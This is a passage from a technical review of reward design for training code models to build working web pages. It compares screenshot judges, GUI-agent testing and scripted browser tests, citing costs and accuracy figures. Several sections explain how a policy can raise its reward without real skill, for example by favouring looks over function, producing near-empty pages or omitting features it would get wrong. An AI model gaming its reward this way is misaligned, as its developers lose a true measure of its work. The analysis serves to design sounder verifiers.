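The third row suggests that a gate is not enough by itself. Without the examples from GPT-4.1, the policy learned to build more working sites, but its rendering rate ended slightly lower than it started. Larger groups raised functional success, from 22.39 percent with two sites per request to 34.79 percent with 32.

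### What a clean console proves

Apart from the gate, only the error log gives this reward direct evidence of how the code runs rather than how the page looks. A browser logs an error to its console when running code fails, for example by calling a function that doesn't exist. But a button with no handler has no code to fail, and the browser doesn't report the missing handler because most elements on a normal page do nothing when clicked. A site can therefore get the full 0.1 for clean logs even if its "Add to cart" button does nothing.

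The WebGen-R1 verifier can also miss a click handler that would crash, because it opens pages without clicking anything. When Jiang and colleagues later had an agent test generated sites, it clicked "About Us" on a recruitment portal and "Suppliers" on a golf travel site, twice each, and neither page changed.

The console also does not reveal code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues give an example from a site where they had deliberately inserted a fault. A script submitted a new record and the page displayed a message that "Test Record" had been added successfully, but the table had four rows both before and after the click.

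A working site can still log errors. For example, one image that fails to load can leave an error in the console of a shop whose cart works. A clean log is good evidence that the page loaded without crashing, but very weak evidence that anything on it works.

### Screenshots or an agent

Jiang and colleagues know that screenshots can hide broken handlers. They still reject GUI agents as a source of reward because an agent has too many possible interactions to explore, needs many slow and expensive model calls, and makes mistakes that add noise to the reward.

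The argument that screenshot judging takes less computation than browser testing is sound. Chen and colleagues measured both in a training run that scored each site with a screenshot judge and with browser tests scripted by a model. The judge needed 3,037 model calls and 4.7 million input tokens. The browser tests needed 32,463 calls and 203 million input tokens, about 43 times as many tokens as the judge. Scoring a site took 64 seconds on average. WebGen-R1 trained for 400 steps with a batch size of 256, which involved at least 102,400 sites. Verifying them one at a time at that speed would take about 1,800 hours, though many sites can run in parallel.

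Browser testing is practical in a smaller run, however. Chen and colleagues sampled only 3,200 sites and finished training in 6.1 hours on eight GPUs. Screenshot judging can also require a lot of compute. ReLook used 64 GPUs, half of them for the critic, and each training step took 80 minutes.

The argument about noise is weaker. An agent's occasional mistakes should partly cancel out, but a screenshot judge makes the same omission every time, because a screenshot doesn't show what any button does. Jiang and colleagues also use an agent to measure functional success. This is reasonable for an average over many test cases, but it still shows that they don't consider agents useless.

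A stronger reason for doubt is their own observation that larger models seem to produce attractive designs more easily than correct function. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 had nearly equal appearance grades, 3.39 and 3.34, but their functional success rates were 18.69 and 46.53 percent. If appearance is easier to get right, a reward based almost entirely on it concentrates training on the easier part of the task.

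Across the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues compared with their own, WebGen-R1, the correlation between appearance grades and functional success is 0.86. Grading screenshots would therefore be quite a good way to choose among those models. The grades are less reliable as a training reward, because the policy can learn to raise them without gaining whatever skill normally accompanies a good design. WebGen-R1 received the highest appearance grade, from the same model that had graded it in training. A straight line fitted to the other 15 models predicts functional success of about 48 percent at that grade, but WebGen-R1 achieved 29.21 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, because Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training, falls almost as far below the line.

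Scores by type of test case show a similar imbalance. WebGen-R1 rose from 0 to 54.92 percent on cases about visual design, close to GPT-5's 62.73 percent. On cases about functions, it rose from 0 to 15.90 percent, less than half of GPT-5's 36.93 percent. The reward may not be the only cause, because Qwen3-32B is nearly as lopsided, with 32.47 percent on design and 11.42 percent on functions. The imbalance is smaller in stronger models but still present. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model that Wang and colleagues compared, scored 80.3 percent on design and 45.7 percent on functions.

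## Operating the page with an agent

Testing whether a button works requires pressing it. A GUI agent can do this without a script written for the particular page, because it chooses each action by looking at the screen. The agent receives the request and a screenshot, then picks an action for a browser to carry out. It repeats this with each new state of the page until it decides the test is finished or reaches its action limit. A judge, sometimes the same model, scores the record of screenshots and actions, called a trajectory, and the score becomes all or part of the reward.

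### One item into the cart

Suppose an agent has to test a shop page whose cart works. It can still go wrong in four places.

The agent needs a plan. The request mentions only a cart, so the agent has to work out that it should add a product, check the number beside the cart icon, and open the cart to check its contents. With a poor plan, it could use all its actions on the navigation menu. Planning doesn't seem to be the weakest point, though. In *WebGen-Agent*, human graders found that 98.3 percent of the test instructions written by four models covered at least three quarters of the site's requirements.

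Next, the agent must locate the control. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, draw a number in the top left corner of each element, and the agent answers with the number of the element it selects. In the prompt, they warn the agent not to confuse these labels with other numbers on the page, such as calendar dates. Prices on a shop page could cause the same mistake.

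The agent then performs the action. A click on the right button can fail even when the page's code is correct, because the page may still be loading or the customer may have to choose a size before adding a shirt to the cart.

Finally, a judge has to decide whether the action worked. If the number beside the cart changes from 0 to 1, the screenshots before and after differ by only a few pixels, which the judge can overlook. A correct response can also look like a failure. Clicking the navigation button for the page that is already open changes nothing, so Xiao, Jiang and colleagues prompt the agent to visit another page first and then come back.

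Most of these errors make a working cart look broken. A careless judge can also pass a broken cart by accepting the message "Added!" while the number stays at 0. Errors accumulate across stages, so if each of the four stages independently goes right 95 percent of the time, the whole test goes right only 81 percent of the time.

### WebGen-Agent

*WebGen-Agent* describes a system in which a coding model builds a site in up to 20 steps. At each step the model edits the code, and the system installs the dependencies and starts the site. If that fails, the model gets the error message. Otherwise a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, grades a screenshot of the landing page from 0 to 5 and suggests improvements. The coding model writes instructions for a GUI agent to test the site only once it considers the appearance satisfactory, so the system doesn't run this resource-intensive test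 on visibly unfinished pages. A model then grades the agent's trajectory from 1 (nearly every function fails) to 5 (everything works).

For training, the two grades add up to a reward for each step *j*:

*r*ⱼ = screenshot score + agent score

GRPO compares this reward with the rewards of all steps in five attempts at the same request, and applies the resulting advantage only to the code written in that step. A step that breaks the cart therefore gets a low reward even if a later step repairs it. Two alternatives did worse on WebGen-Bench. Accuracy was 38.7 percent when each step was also credited with the rewards of later steps, and 42.5 percent when the whole attempt received the reward of its best step.

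The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which first learned to imitate about 700 trajectories from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning then used 500 requests.

| Training | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Appearance (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then screenshot score | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then agent score | 40.4% | 3.4 |
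| Imitation, then both scores | 45.4% | 3.7 |

The sum worked much better than either score alone. Surprisingly, the agent score alone improved function no more than the screenshot score did, since the 0.2-point difference between them is about one test case in 647. Perhaps the agent's five whole-number grades often tie and a second score separates the tied steps, but the experiment doesn't test this. A second policy, Qwen3-8B, gained a little less from the full reward, rising from 38.6 to 43.4 percent.

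The agent's benefit is clearer when its findings are used as advice instead of reward. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code with no further training, screenshot feedback raised accuracy from 45.9 to 46.6 percent, and adding the agent's feedback raised it to 49.9 percent. The appearance score fell slightly, from 3.6 to 3.4, probably because fixing the functions sometimes damaged the design.

Human annotators accepted between 89.6 and 92.2 percent of the agent grades as accurate. However, they judged the same trajectories the model had graded and didn't use the sites themselves, so a feature the agent never found would have looked absent to them too. The published grading prompt also reverses its pass rule, so that a test counts as passed if the trajectory reveals a flaw. The definitions of the five grades are correct, so the error probably did little harm to the reward.

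### AesCoder

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues give the agent a much smaller role. They trained two models, AesCoder-4B and AesCoder-7B, with the reward

*r* = 0.1 · *r*_exec + 0.8 · *r*_static + 0.1 · *r*_interact

The first term measures executability with HTMLHint, a rule-based syntax checker, because browsers tolerate many coding errors and a crash test would reveal little. A page gets 1 if it passes and −1 if it doesn't. For the second term, GPT-5 grades a full-page screenshot on how well it matches the request, how good the visual design is and how coherent the layout is.

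The third term comes from a GUI agent running on GPT-4o. The agent lists the page's main interactions, ranks them by importance and tries the top ones, leaving out any that need an internet connection. Each interaction earns 1 point if the page responds correctly and 0 otherwise. During training the agent tries at most three, because Xiao, Jiang and colleagues knew that GUI agents often fail and wanted at least the most prominent controls tested. The term's low weight also limits the effect of the agent's mistakes. But if the three terms have the same scale, appearance counts eight times as much as behaviour.

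Both models first learned from 358,000 examples of charts and web pages, then trained with this reward on 20,000 requests. With reinforcement learning, the 4B model's average number of successful interactions on OpenDesign, the same researchers' benchmark of 840 requests, rose from 0.62 to 1.04, and the 7B model's rose from 0.70 to 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.92 and GPT-5 1.37. The 4B model's appearance score also rose, from 78.1 to 81.9 out of 100.

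This is a large gain in interaction for a term with a weight of 0.1, and the term may not have caused it. In the comparison run, a model graded the HTML as text, and the 4B policy reached only 0.71 interactions. But that run dropped both the agent and the screenshots, and a page with a clearer design may be easier for an agent to operate. The benchmark also uses the same kind of agent as the reward. Human comparisons offer some reassurance, since evaluators preferred AesCoder's pages more than 55 percent of the time against two larger open models, and nearly half the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

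### Why games need longer tests

Three interactions are enough to open a menu, add a product and try the search box, but they reveal little about a game. *PlayCoder: Making LLM-Generated GUI Code Playable* (2026) argues that whether such an application is correct depends on how its state develops over a sequence of actions. In Snake, for example, pressing the first arrow key shows only that the snake can turn. The snake must also grow when it eats, the game must end when the snake hits itself, and a new game must start with a score of zero. A tester can check the restart only after playing long enough to lose.

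Ordinary websites have such faults too. A shopping cart might add two products correctly but keep the old total when the customer removes one, so a tester needs at least three actions to notice the fault. This is a corner case on a shop page, but nearly everything of interest in a game happens after the third action.

Many games also run in real time. A model may need several seconds to choose a key, and in a game like Snake, the snake may have hit the wall by then. Wang and colleagues, whose system WebCatalyst trains mainly on requests for games, solve this with a verifier called the GUI Assessor. It opens each page in a browser with a virtual clock that advances only when the system moves it, so the game stays paused while the model chooses. The agent can also time its actions. If the snake will line up with the food in 240 milliseconds, the agent can have the browser wait that long and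 then hold the left arrow for 80 milliseconds. After an instantaneous action, the clock runs for 50 milliseconds before the next screenshot to give the page time to respond.

The agent can click, hover, move the mouse, press a key, press two keys together, type, wait or stop. It receives the screenshot, a record of its earlier turns, a list of up to 40 controls from the DOM, and the first 12,000 characters of the page's code. The code is especially useful for games drawn on a canvas, because the DOM lists a canvas as a single element whatever it displays. To click one tile on a board, the agent has to work out the tile's coordinates from the screenshot and the code.

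A session lasts up to eight turns. After each one, a step judge compares the screenshots before and after the action. It scores whether the display stayed stable and readable, how clearly the page responded, whether the action reached its target and, with a weight of only 10 percent, whether the player made progress. The agent doesn't wait for these scores but continues with its next turn. At the end, a session judge reads all the step reports and gives seven scores, such as the reliability of the interactions and the fit with the request. The final score is

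*R* = min(weighted average of the seven scores, cap)

The cap prevents a page with a serious fault from scoring well on looks. For instance, a game gets at most 35 points out of 100 if its Start button does nothing when the agent clicks it correctly.

Eight turns is still not long. A drawn game of two-player tic-tac-toe takes nine moves, so the assessor can't reach one.

With the GUI Assessor as the only reward, the policy, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its score for how well 156 mini-games functioned from 56.1 to 60.5, but the games became less attractive until Wang and colleagues added a correction. Accuracy on WebGen-Bench also rose, from 48.8 to 52.2 percent, and the complete system reached 56.9 percent after only 640 requests. Practice on games evidently helps with ordinary websites, but Wang and colleagues left other mixtures of tasks to future work, so it is unknown whether it helps more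 than practice on websites would.

### What an agent costs and how often it fails

In *InterWebCoder*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of agent testing in a training run on 102 websites. The agent, GPT-5.6-Luna, operated the browser through the Browser Use tool. Computing the reward took an average of 214.0 seconds per sample, or 39.9 percent of the training time, more than either generating the pages or updating the policy. The agent took an average of 16 interaction steps per task and had a mean success rate of 65.8 percent.

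An agent that rarely makes mistakes on individual steps can still fail often on long tasks. If all 16 steps had to succeed and failures were independent, a 65.8 percent success rate would mean that each step succeeded 97.4 percent of the time.

But the 65.8 percent figure probably understates the agent's ability. The agent was testing pages written by a policy still in training, and no agent can complete a task on a page where the necessary button doesn't work. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 48.0 percent of actions succeeded on pages from the untrained policy and 67.4 percent on pages from the trained one, which suggests that an agent's success rate depends heavily on the pages. Xiao, Dai and colleagues don't separate failures caused by the agent from failures caused by the page.

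They also compared existing rewards using the same 9-billion-parameter policy. WebGen-Agent's reward took 130 seconds per sample and 16,699 tokens from an external model. WebGen-R1's screenshot-based reward took 92 seconds and 6,684 tokens. The agent adds only 38 seconds, perhaps because both methods must also build and run the site. Test scripts prepared in advance took 2.08 seconds and needed no external model.

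Longer sessions cost much more. The GUI Assessor uses about 121,600 tokens per page, roughly half of them to choose actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, this comes to 34 cents per page, or $1,075 for the 3,200 pages in the training run. Testing the 80 pages of one training step took about 40 minutes, mainly because the provider limited requests per minute. At the same price per page, testing the 102,400 or more sites that went into training WebGen-R1 would have cost at least $34,000.

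A cheaper model can save money, but not just any model will do. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with two open models that could run on their own GPUs, and checked each version of the assessor against researchers' ratings of more than 70 pages:

| Model in the GUI Assessor | Correlation with human ratings | WebGen-Bench accuracy after training | Game functionality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
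| No training | – | 48.8% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.61 | 49.2% | 62.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.84 | 59.0% | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 56.9% | 63.2 |

Training with the weakest assessor hardly improved ordinary websites, although the games still worked better. The newer open model did as well as the commercial one overall but needed about 192 GPU-hours, compared with 27 when the commercial model did the testing elsewhere.

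### When the agent fails on a working page

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot distinguish the agent's mistakes from faults in the page. A page gets a point only if it responds correctly, so it scores 0 whether the agent clicks in the wrong place or the button is dead. Suppose four shop pages all have working carts, but the agent misses the button on the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.58 for the first three pages and −1.73 for the fourth. Training then makes the fourth page's code less likely, although nothing is wrong with it.

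Random misses mainly slow learning, like other noise in a reward. If the agent succeeds on 65.8 percent of working carts and never passes a broken one, working carts still receive an average reward of 0.658, compared with 0 for broken ones.

If the agent misses working features more often in some designs than in others, the reward is consistently skewed. Suppose the agent finds a button labelled "Add to cart" 90 percent of the time, but a plain icon only 60 percent of the time. Both carts work, yet the one with the label gets a reward 0.3 higher on average, so training favours the label.

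Xiao, Jiang and colleagues offer the partial defence that an agent's failures also reveal non-standard or poor design. That is reasonable for the plain icon, which some customers would overlook too, but it doesn't cover designs the agent has no way to operate. Their agent can click, type, wait and press the arrow keys, so a task board where users drag cards between columns earns nothing for the dragging, even if it works perfectly. The GUI Assessor's eight actions don't include dragging either.

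Wang and colleagues try to attribute each failure to the right cause. The browser records which element each click actually hit, and the step judge uses this record to label the failure. The labels distinguish a click that missed its target, a correct click that had no effect, an illegal game move, a mistimed action, and a case that the evidence doesn't settle. A missed click mainly lowers the execution score, which makes up a quarter of the step's interaction score. A page that ignores a correct click also loses points for its response. A game that clearly rejects an illegal move can still score well.

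This reduces the penalty on a working page, but the page still loses the execution points, and the miss takes up one of the eight turns the agent could have used to show that something worked.

### Planning once

Much of the compute an agent uses goes to calling a model again after every action. *Bringing Code ALIVE* (ICML, 2026) describes a verifier for browser mini-games that plans once and then analyses the DOM. On the shop page, a model would plan in advance to click "Add to cart" and predict that the number beside the icon will become 1. A program could then click the button and read the number from the DOM, so no model would need to spot the change in a screenshot.

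*Bringing Code ALIVE* reports that its method finds functional flaws significantly better than static judges and is orders of magnitude more efficient than GUI agents. If a check takes an agent 214 seconds, a hundredfold saving would reduce it to about two seconds. The paper uses the method to select examples for supervised training and as a reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting model, ALIVE-Coder, outperformed others at generating interactive pages.

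Finding more functional flaws than a static judge is fairly easy, because most such flaws don't show in a still image. A fixed plan also gives up the agent's main advantage, its ability to react. If the shop requires a size after the first click, an agent can choose one and carry on, but a plan without that step will leave the cart empty, and a working page will be counted as broken. This error is more likely in games with random events, and a game drawn on a canvas may leave little in the DOM to read. Planning once therefore suits pages whose responses a model can predict from the request and the code, but an agent that looks at the screen between moves is still better for long or unpredictable games.

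## Building executable tests for open-ended requests

A script can test a page in about two seconds and needs no model while it runs, so it avoids most of the time and compute a GUI agent needs. But a script has to contain the expected result, and an open-ended request doesn't supply one. Researchers can still build part of the missing oracle. Some checks apply to almost any page. For the rest, a model can infer the required behaviour from the request, or an agent can record it on a real website that does something similar.

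### Checks that need no expected result

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed comparing several runs of a program with one another instead of checking one run against a known answer. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a path of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path back must have the same length, so a tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the lengths differ, at least one of them is wrong. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes the idea as a move from ground-truth oracles to relation oracles.

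Web pages have many such relations. If a customer filters the shop's products by colour and then clears the filter, the original list must return. Applying the filter can also only remove products, never add them. If *L* is the set of products on display, then

*L*(after filtering) ⊆ *L*(before)  and  *L*(after clearing) = *L*(before)

A script can check both without knowing what the shop sells.

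These relations are necessary but not sufficient. A filter button with no code behind it satisfies both, because the list never changes. A reward made only of such relations would therefore give full marks to a page whose controls do nothing, so a useful check must also require a change. *WebVibe* passes an interaction only if the main content or the area around the control changes visibly, and the right items appear while the excluded ones disappear. A button that only highlights itself doesn't count as a visible change. Checking for the right items requires an expected result, which *WebVibe* has because it builds each reference site from a plan that lists what every control should do.

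Published training systems seem to use only isolated metamorphic relations, without calling them that. *WebVibe*, for example, requires the browser's Back button to undo each step of navigation.

Outside training, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations*, had a language model infer relations for 214 interface components, such as dropdown menus, from four widely used libraries. Reviewers checked 420 of the relations and found 88.6 percent usable. The libraries' own tests verified 42.5 to 47.6 percent of the inferred relations, depending on the model. In most of the remaining cases, a test performed the relevant action but didn't check the result. For example, one test made a dropdown menu adjust its position but never checked where the menu ended up.

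That model could read each component's documentation, but a generated page comes only with its own code. A model that infers relations from faulty code may describe the fault as intended behaviour. The request could replace the documentation, but it is much shorter.

Another general check uses a script to narrow the browser window to the width of a phone and test whether anything runs off the edge. Two training systems use related layout rules. *CommerceVibe* (2026), which trains a model to write product advertisements as HTML, penalizes overflowing text, overlapping text and elements outside the canvas. A policy could avoid most text errors by writing hardly any text, so the reward also penalizes designs that leave out most of the text. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to produce teaching materials, geometric rules make up 40 percent of the reward for slides. But slides and most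 advertisements have a fixed size, so these results don't show how well a resizing check would work as a reward.

Accessibility rules have the clearest record in training. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, used them as the whole reward. Their verifier runs axe-core, an open-source program that tests a page against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and lists the elements that violate them. The reward is

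*r* = max(0, 2 − 0.1 *N*_minor − 0.2 *N*_moderate − 0.3 *N*_serious − 0.4 *N*_critical)

where each *N* is the number of affected elements at that level of severity. A shop page with three critical violations, such as product images without text descriptions, and one serious violation gets 2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 6,800 requests. On 300 other requests, the model's severity-weighted violations per page element fell from 0.38 to 0.15, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for Claude Sonnet 4. A model could exploit this formula by producing almost empty pages, which contain almost nothing that could count as a violation, but the trained model doesn't seem to have done this much. The published totals imply that its pages had roughly a tenth fewer elements after training, while weighted violations fell by 64 percent.

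However, the same program supplied the reward and measured the result. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such tools are precise about the rules they cover but cover only some of the guidelines. For example, they can't tell whether an error message explains the error. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) gives accessibility a smaller role by multiplying a judge's quality score by an accessibility factor. An empty page then gains little from having no violations, because its quality score is low.

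### WebGrader's flows and contracts

These general checks cannot show whether a shop website meets a specific requirement, such as having a cart. Chen and colleagues designed WebGrader to derive requirements like this one from the request.

A model first reads the request, without seeing the page, and lists the interactions the request calls for, known as flows. If the model saw the page first, it might list only the interactions the page offers, and a shop page with no cart would not be tested for one.

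For each flow, the verifier writes a Flow Contract. An invented contract for the shop might contain the following:

| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The shop displays at least one product, and the cart is empty |
| Actions | Choose a size if necessary, add the product, open the cart |
| Target action | The click that adds the product |
| Evidence checkpoints | The cart's contents before and after that click |
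| Postconditions | The cart contains the chosen product, with a quantity of 1 |
| Mandatory observations | The list of items in the open cart |
| Weight | How much the flow counts in the score |

The verifier now uses the page for the first time. In a step called grounding, it searches the source code and the live DOM for an element that fits each action. It then writes a script for Playwright, a tool that controls a browser from a program. Grounding can add set-up steps or try several ways to find a button, but it can't remove a flow.

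The browser then resets the site and runs the script, allowing at most 7 seconds for each action and 20 for each flow. It records screenshots, the DOM, network and console messages, stored data and what remains after a reload. A language model reads the request, the contract and this evidence, and returns Pass, Fail or Inconclusive. A Pass requires that the target action took place and the evidence supports the postconditions.

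### Missing features and verifier errors

A page's functional score is the weighted share of flows that passed, counting only flows with a verdict of Pass or Fail:

*I* = (total weight of flows that passed) / (total weight of flows that passed or failed)

This score makes up 70 percent of the WebGrader reward, and an appearance grade makes up the rest.

Suppose a request requires four equally important flows. Two pass, the page has no control for the third, and the browser crashes during the fourth for reasons unrelated to the page. WebGrader counts the missing control as a failure and excludes the crashed flow, so the score is 2/3. If it also excluded the flow with the missing control, the page would get 2/2, and a policy could raise its reward by omitting features it would otherwise get wrong. If it counted the crash as a failure, the page would get 2/4 and lose reward for something its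 code didn't cause.

The rule is sensible, but it depends on correctly determining whether the website or the verifier caused an inconclusive verdict. During training, 2,159 of the 12,124 verdicts were at first Inconclusive. Chen and colleagues attributed 1,784 of these to the website, because the required control or behaviour was absent, and counted them as failures. They treated the remaining 375, or 3.1 percent of all verdicts, as verifier errors.

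The reclassified cases made up almost a third of all failures in training. Some of them were probably the verifier's own misses. In a later test, on pages where the planted faults left the relevant controls reachable, the verifier performed the target action in only 91.7 percent of the planned flows. Chen and colleagues found that counting the other 375 cases as failures would have changed the top-ranked page in about 3 percent of groups. That check doesn't cover the 1,784 verdicts that may have wrongly counted a working page as a failure.

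### Planted faults

Chen and colleagues needed pages with known faults to measure and improve the verifier. They built working applications for 100 requests, then created up to eight faulty versions of each by changing one piece of its logic at a time. They kept a faulty version only if a comparison with the original confirmed a visible difference in behaviour, which left 778. They used 60 of the applications and their faulty versions to find the verifier's mistakes, 20 to check proposed corrections, and 20 for the final test.

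A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the right answers and traced each mistake to the plan, the grounding, the evidence or the final judgment. It then proposed small corrections, called skills. One skill creates any data a test needs, such as a record to delete. A correction stayed only if it improved results on the second set of pages without making any correct verdict wrong. Chen and colleagues froze the verifier before training the policy so that its standards couldn't change during the run.

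The corrections helped much more when the verifier applied them selectively. Adding every rule to one long prompt raised macro-F1, which averages performance on faulty and clean pages, only from 0.78 to 0.79. Choosing the relevant skills for each case and resolving conflicts between them raised it to 0.92.

The final test used 160 faulty pages and 20 clean ones. Fault recall is the share of faulty pages that the verifier caught, and specificity is the share of clean pages that it accepted:

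| Verifier | Fault recall | Specificity | Inconclusive because of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20% | 90% | 5.0% |
| GUI grader | 60% | 80% | 15.0% |
| Script before corrections | 65% | 80% | 13.3% |
| WebGrader | 85% | 95% | 3.9% |

Fixed rules do badly because 141 of the 160 faults are not immediately visible. The uncorrected script is only slightly better than the GUI grader, so writing a browser test isn't enough. Much of the improvement from correcting the script came from reaching the right state before judging it. The corrections raised the share of flows in which the script performed the target action from 78.1 to 91.7 percent.

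The recall figures are based on a reasonable number of faults, but the specificity figures are based on only 20 clean pages. WebGrader accepted 19 of them, and the uncorrected script accepted 16. WebGrader's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to almost 100 percent. Specificity matters for training because a false alarm penalizes a working page.

Chen and colleagues also report a precision of 99.3 percent, so almost every page WebGrader rejected was faulty. But the test had eight faulty pages for every clean one, which left few chances for a false alarm. With equal numbers of each, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 94 percent.

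WebGrader's detection rate fell as faults took more actions to expose, from 93.3 percent for one action to 87.5 percent for two or three and 78.9 percent for four or more. It also caught only 81.0 percent of faults in searching, filtering and sorting. Metamorphic relations might help with these faults, because a script can check that clearing a search restores the list, with no need for a model to determine what the list should contain.

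Pages from a policy in training may be harder to test than these. Each test page had a single fault in an otherwise working application, while a weak policy's page can have several faults and lack whole features. The test pages also covered the same application categories and kinds of fault as the pages that led to the corrections. The 85 percent is therefore good evidence that the corrections work on new pages of the same kind, but weaker evidence about the pages an untrained policy writes.

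### InterWebCoder's recorded tests

Xiao, Dai and colleagues get the expected results from real websites instead. InterWebCoder trains a policy on a narrower task than an open-ended request. The policy receives screenshots of a site before and after each action in a series, and has to write a page that looks and behaves the same way. The recorded site serves as a derived oracle, as a reference image would, but it also covers behaviour.

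A language model wrote 2,058 tasks for 275 popular websites. A GUI agent carried out each task on the real site while the system recorded its actions and the resulting screens. The average task took 10.8 steps. In one task, the agent followed the company Salesforce on a professional networking site. The recording provides the action, a click on the "Follow" button, and the expected result, which is that the button's label changes to "Following" and a confirmation appears.

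The code of real websites is full of tracking scripts, advertisements and calls to outside services, so a coding agent rebuilt the relevant part of each site as a clean, self-contained page. The agent had to give each element used in the test a prescribed test ID, which is a name in the HTML such as `follow-button-salesforce`. A model then read the relevant parts of the new page's code and wrote a test script that finds elements by these IDs, interacts with them and checks the results.

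When a script fails on a rebuilt page, the fault can lie in either one. Xiao, Dai and colleagues use rules to decide the clear cases:

- The page is at fault if a required test ID is missing or appears twice, or if the element is hidden or disabled when the script needs it.
- The script is at fault if it refers to an element outside the specification, performs the steps in the wrong order, or tries to select an option from something that isn't a list.
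- If the script performs an action but the expected change doesn't follow, the cause is uncertain. The page may have done the wrong thing, or the test may have been too strict or too impatient. A language model studies the evidence and decides.

The system repairs only the part at fault and runs the test again, for up to four rounds. It keeps a page and its script only if every check passes and the screens average at least 90 percent similarity to the recorded ones. Of the 2,058 tasks, 1,736 produced such a pair.

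Repair accounts for most of this success. In a trial on 249 tasks, 15.7 percent passed when the model wrote the script without seeing the page's code and nothing was repaired. With both the code and repair, 91.2 percent passed. Of the 210 failures without either, 99 were of the uncertain kind, so the result often depended on the language model's judgment.

A high pass rate shows that the scripts accept the pages they were written for, but not that they would reject broken ones. Repair could even weaken a script, since one way to fix a test that is "too strict" is to relax it. Xiao, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings are "guidance rather than exact oracles" and that their method requires only that the page and test be consistent with each other. A trial with planted faults, like WebGrader's, would show how many the scripts miss.

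### Training on the recorded tests

The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, first learned to imitate the 1,736 rebuilt pages. GRPO then ran for 500 steps on 1,100 of the tasks, with 32 candidate pages per task. Half of the reward is the share of checks a page passes, and the other half is the average CLIP similarity between its screens and the recorded ones.

Computing the reward with a prepared script took over 97 percent less time than computing the WebGen-Agent or WebGen-R1 reward. Overall training became only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster, because writing the pages and updating the policy still take most of the time. Preparing tests for all 2,058 tasks would cost about $120 at the trial's average of 6 cents per task, and the system can reuse each script for every candidate page.

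Xiao, Dai and colleagues tested the policy on two benchmarks in which models reproduce interactive pages, IWR-Bench and Vision2Web. Both score function and appearance from 0 to 100:

| Training | IWR-Bench, function | IWR-Bench, appearance | Vision2Web, function | Vision2Web, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| Imitation only | 15.8 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 32.5 |
| GRPO only | 31.5 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 29.2 |
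| Both | 46.4 | 53.6 | 59.3 | 37.5 |

Imitation made the pages look better but work worse, even though every example the policy imitated had passed its tests. Reinforcement learning made the pages work better, and the improvement was far larger when imitation came first. The finished model's overall scores, 48.5 and 48.4, are close to Claude Sonnet 5's 50.9 and 47.6, but well below GPT-5.6-Luna's 75.7 and 57.2.

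These gains are convincing because neither benchmark uses InterWebCoder's scripts. In both benchmarks, models operate the pages and judge the results, so the policy can't have improved merely by learning the quirks of its own tests. But all the GRPO runs used both halves of the reward, so they don't show how much the functional checks contributed on their own.

### Working pages with other identifiers

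Suppose a policy writes a follow button that works but gives it the ID `follow-salesforce`. The script looks for `follow-button-salesforce`, doesn't find it, and records a failure. Any later step that depends on the click will probably fail too.

The risk is serious in InterWebCoder because the policy receives only screenshots, not the test specification. Screenshots don't show test IDs, so the policy has to guess them from conventions it has learned. Before fine-tuning, pages from Qwen3.5-9B contained 6.9 percent of the required IDs on average and passed 0.75 percent of the test steps. The same model completed 20.6 percent of the actions on IWR-Bench, where a model finds each element from a description in ordinary language. The tasks differ, but the large gap suggests that the test scripts rejected many working elements because of their IDs.

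Xiao, Dai and colleagues respond by teaching the policy the required test IDs. Test IDs make up less than 1 percent of the code, so they give those tokens twice the normal weight during imitation. In one experiment, fine-tuning on 200 examples of mixed length raised the average share of required IDs present to 85.8 percent. But only 22.5 percent of pages contained all of them, so most working pages would still have failed at least one check. The policy would not have to guess the IDs if its prompt listed them, as they already do for the coding agent that rebuilds the sites.

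The same problem affected *CogEvol* when its developers selected examples for fine-tuning. Their check recognized a page's controls only by identifiers typical of sliders, so it rejected valid simulations that used drop-down lists or checkboxes. Correcting the check re-admitted 4,412 pages, more than half of those that had failed. Used as a reward, the faulty check would have taught the policy to put sliders on every page.

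*WebVibe* finds controls by their visible labels and their region of the page. This is fairer because its policy can read most of the labels in the screenshots it receives of the target site. With tests of this kind and a visual score as the reward, 100 steps of GRPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's functional score on Vision2Web from 34.3 to 43.4. Some of that gain came from the model learning to finish its pages instead of repeating itself until it ran out of space.

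A test that finds elements by their visible labels can still fail a working page. In one of *WebVibe*'s examples, a search should have shortened a list from eight rows to three. The script couldn't find the search field by its label, so it couldn't run the search. All eight rows remained, and the page would have failed even if its search worked.

Labels are also less suitable for open-ended requests, where the policy can choose "Buy" instead of "Add to cart". WebGrader instead searches each page for an element with the right role and meaning. This requires a model to examine every new page, and verifying a page took about ten model calls on average. A fixed script takes less compute because it relies on names agreed on beforehand.

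### Where a model still decides

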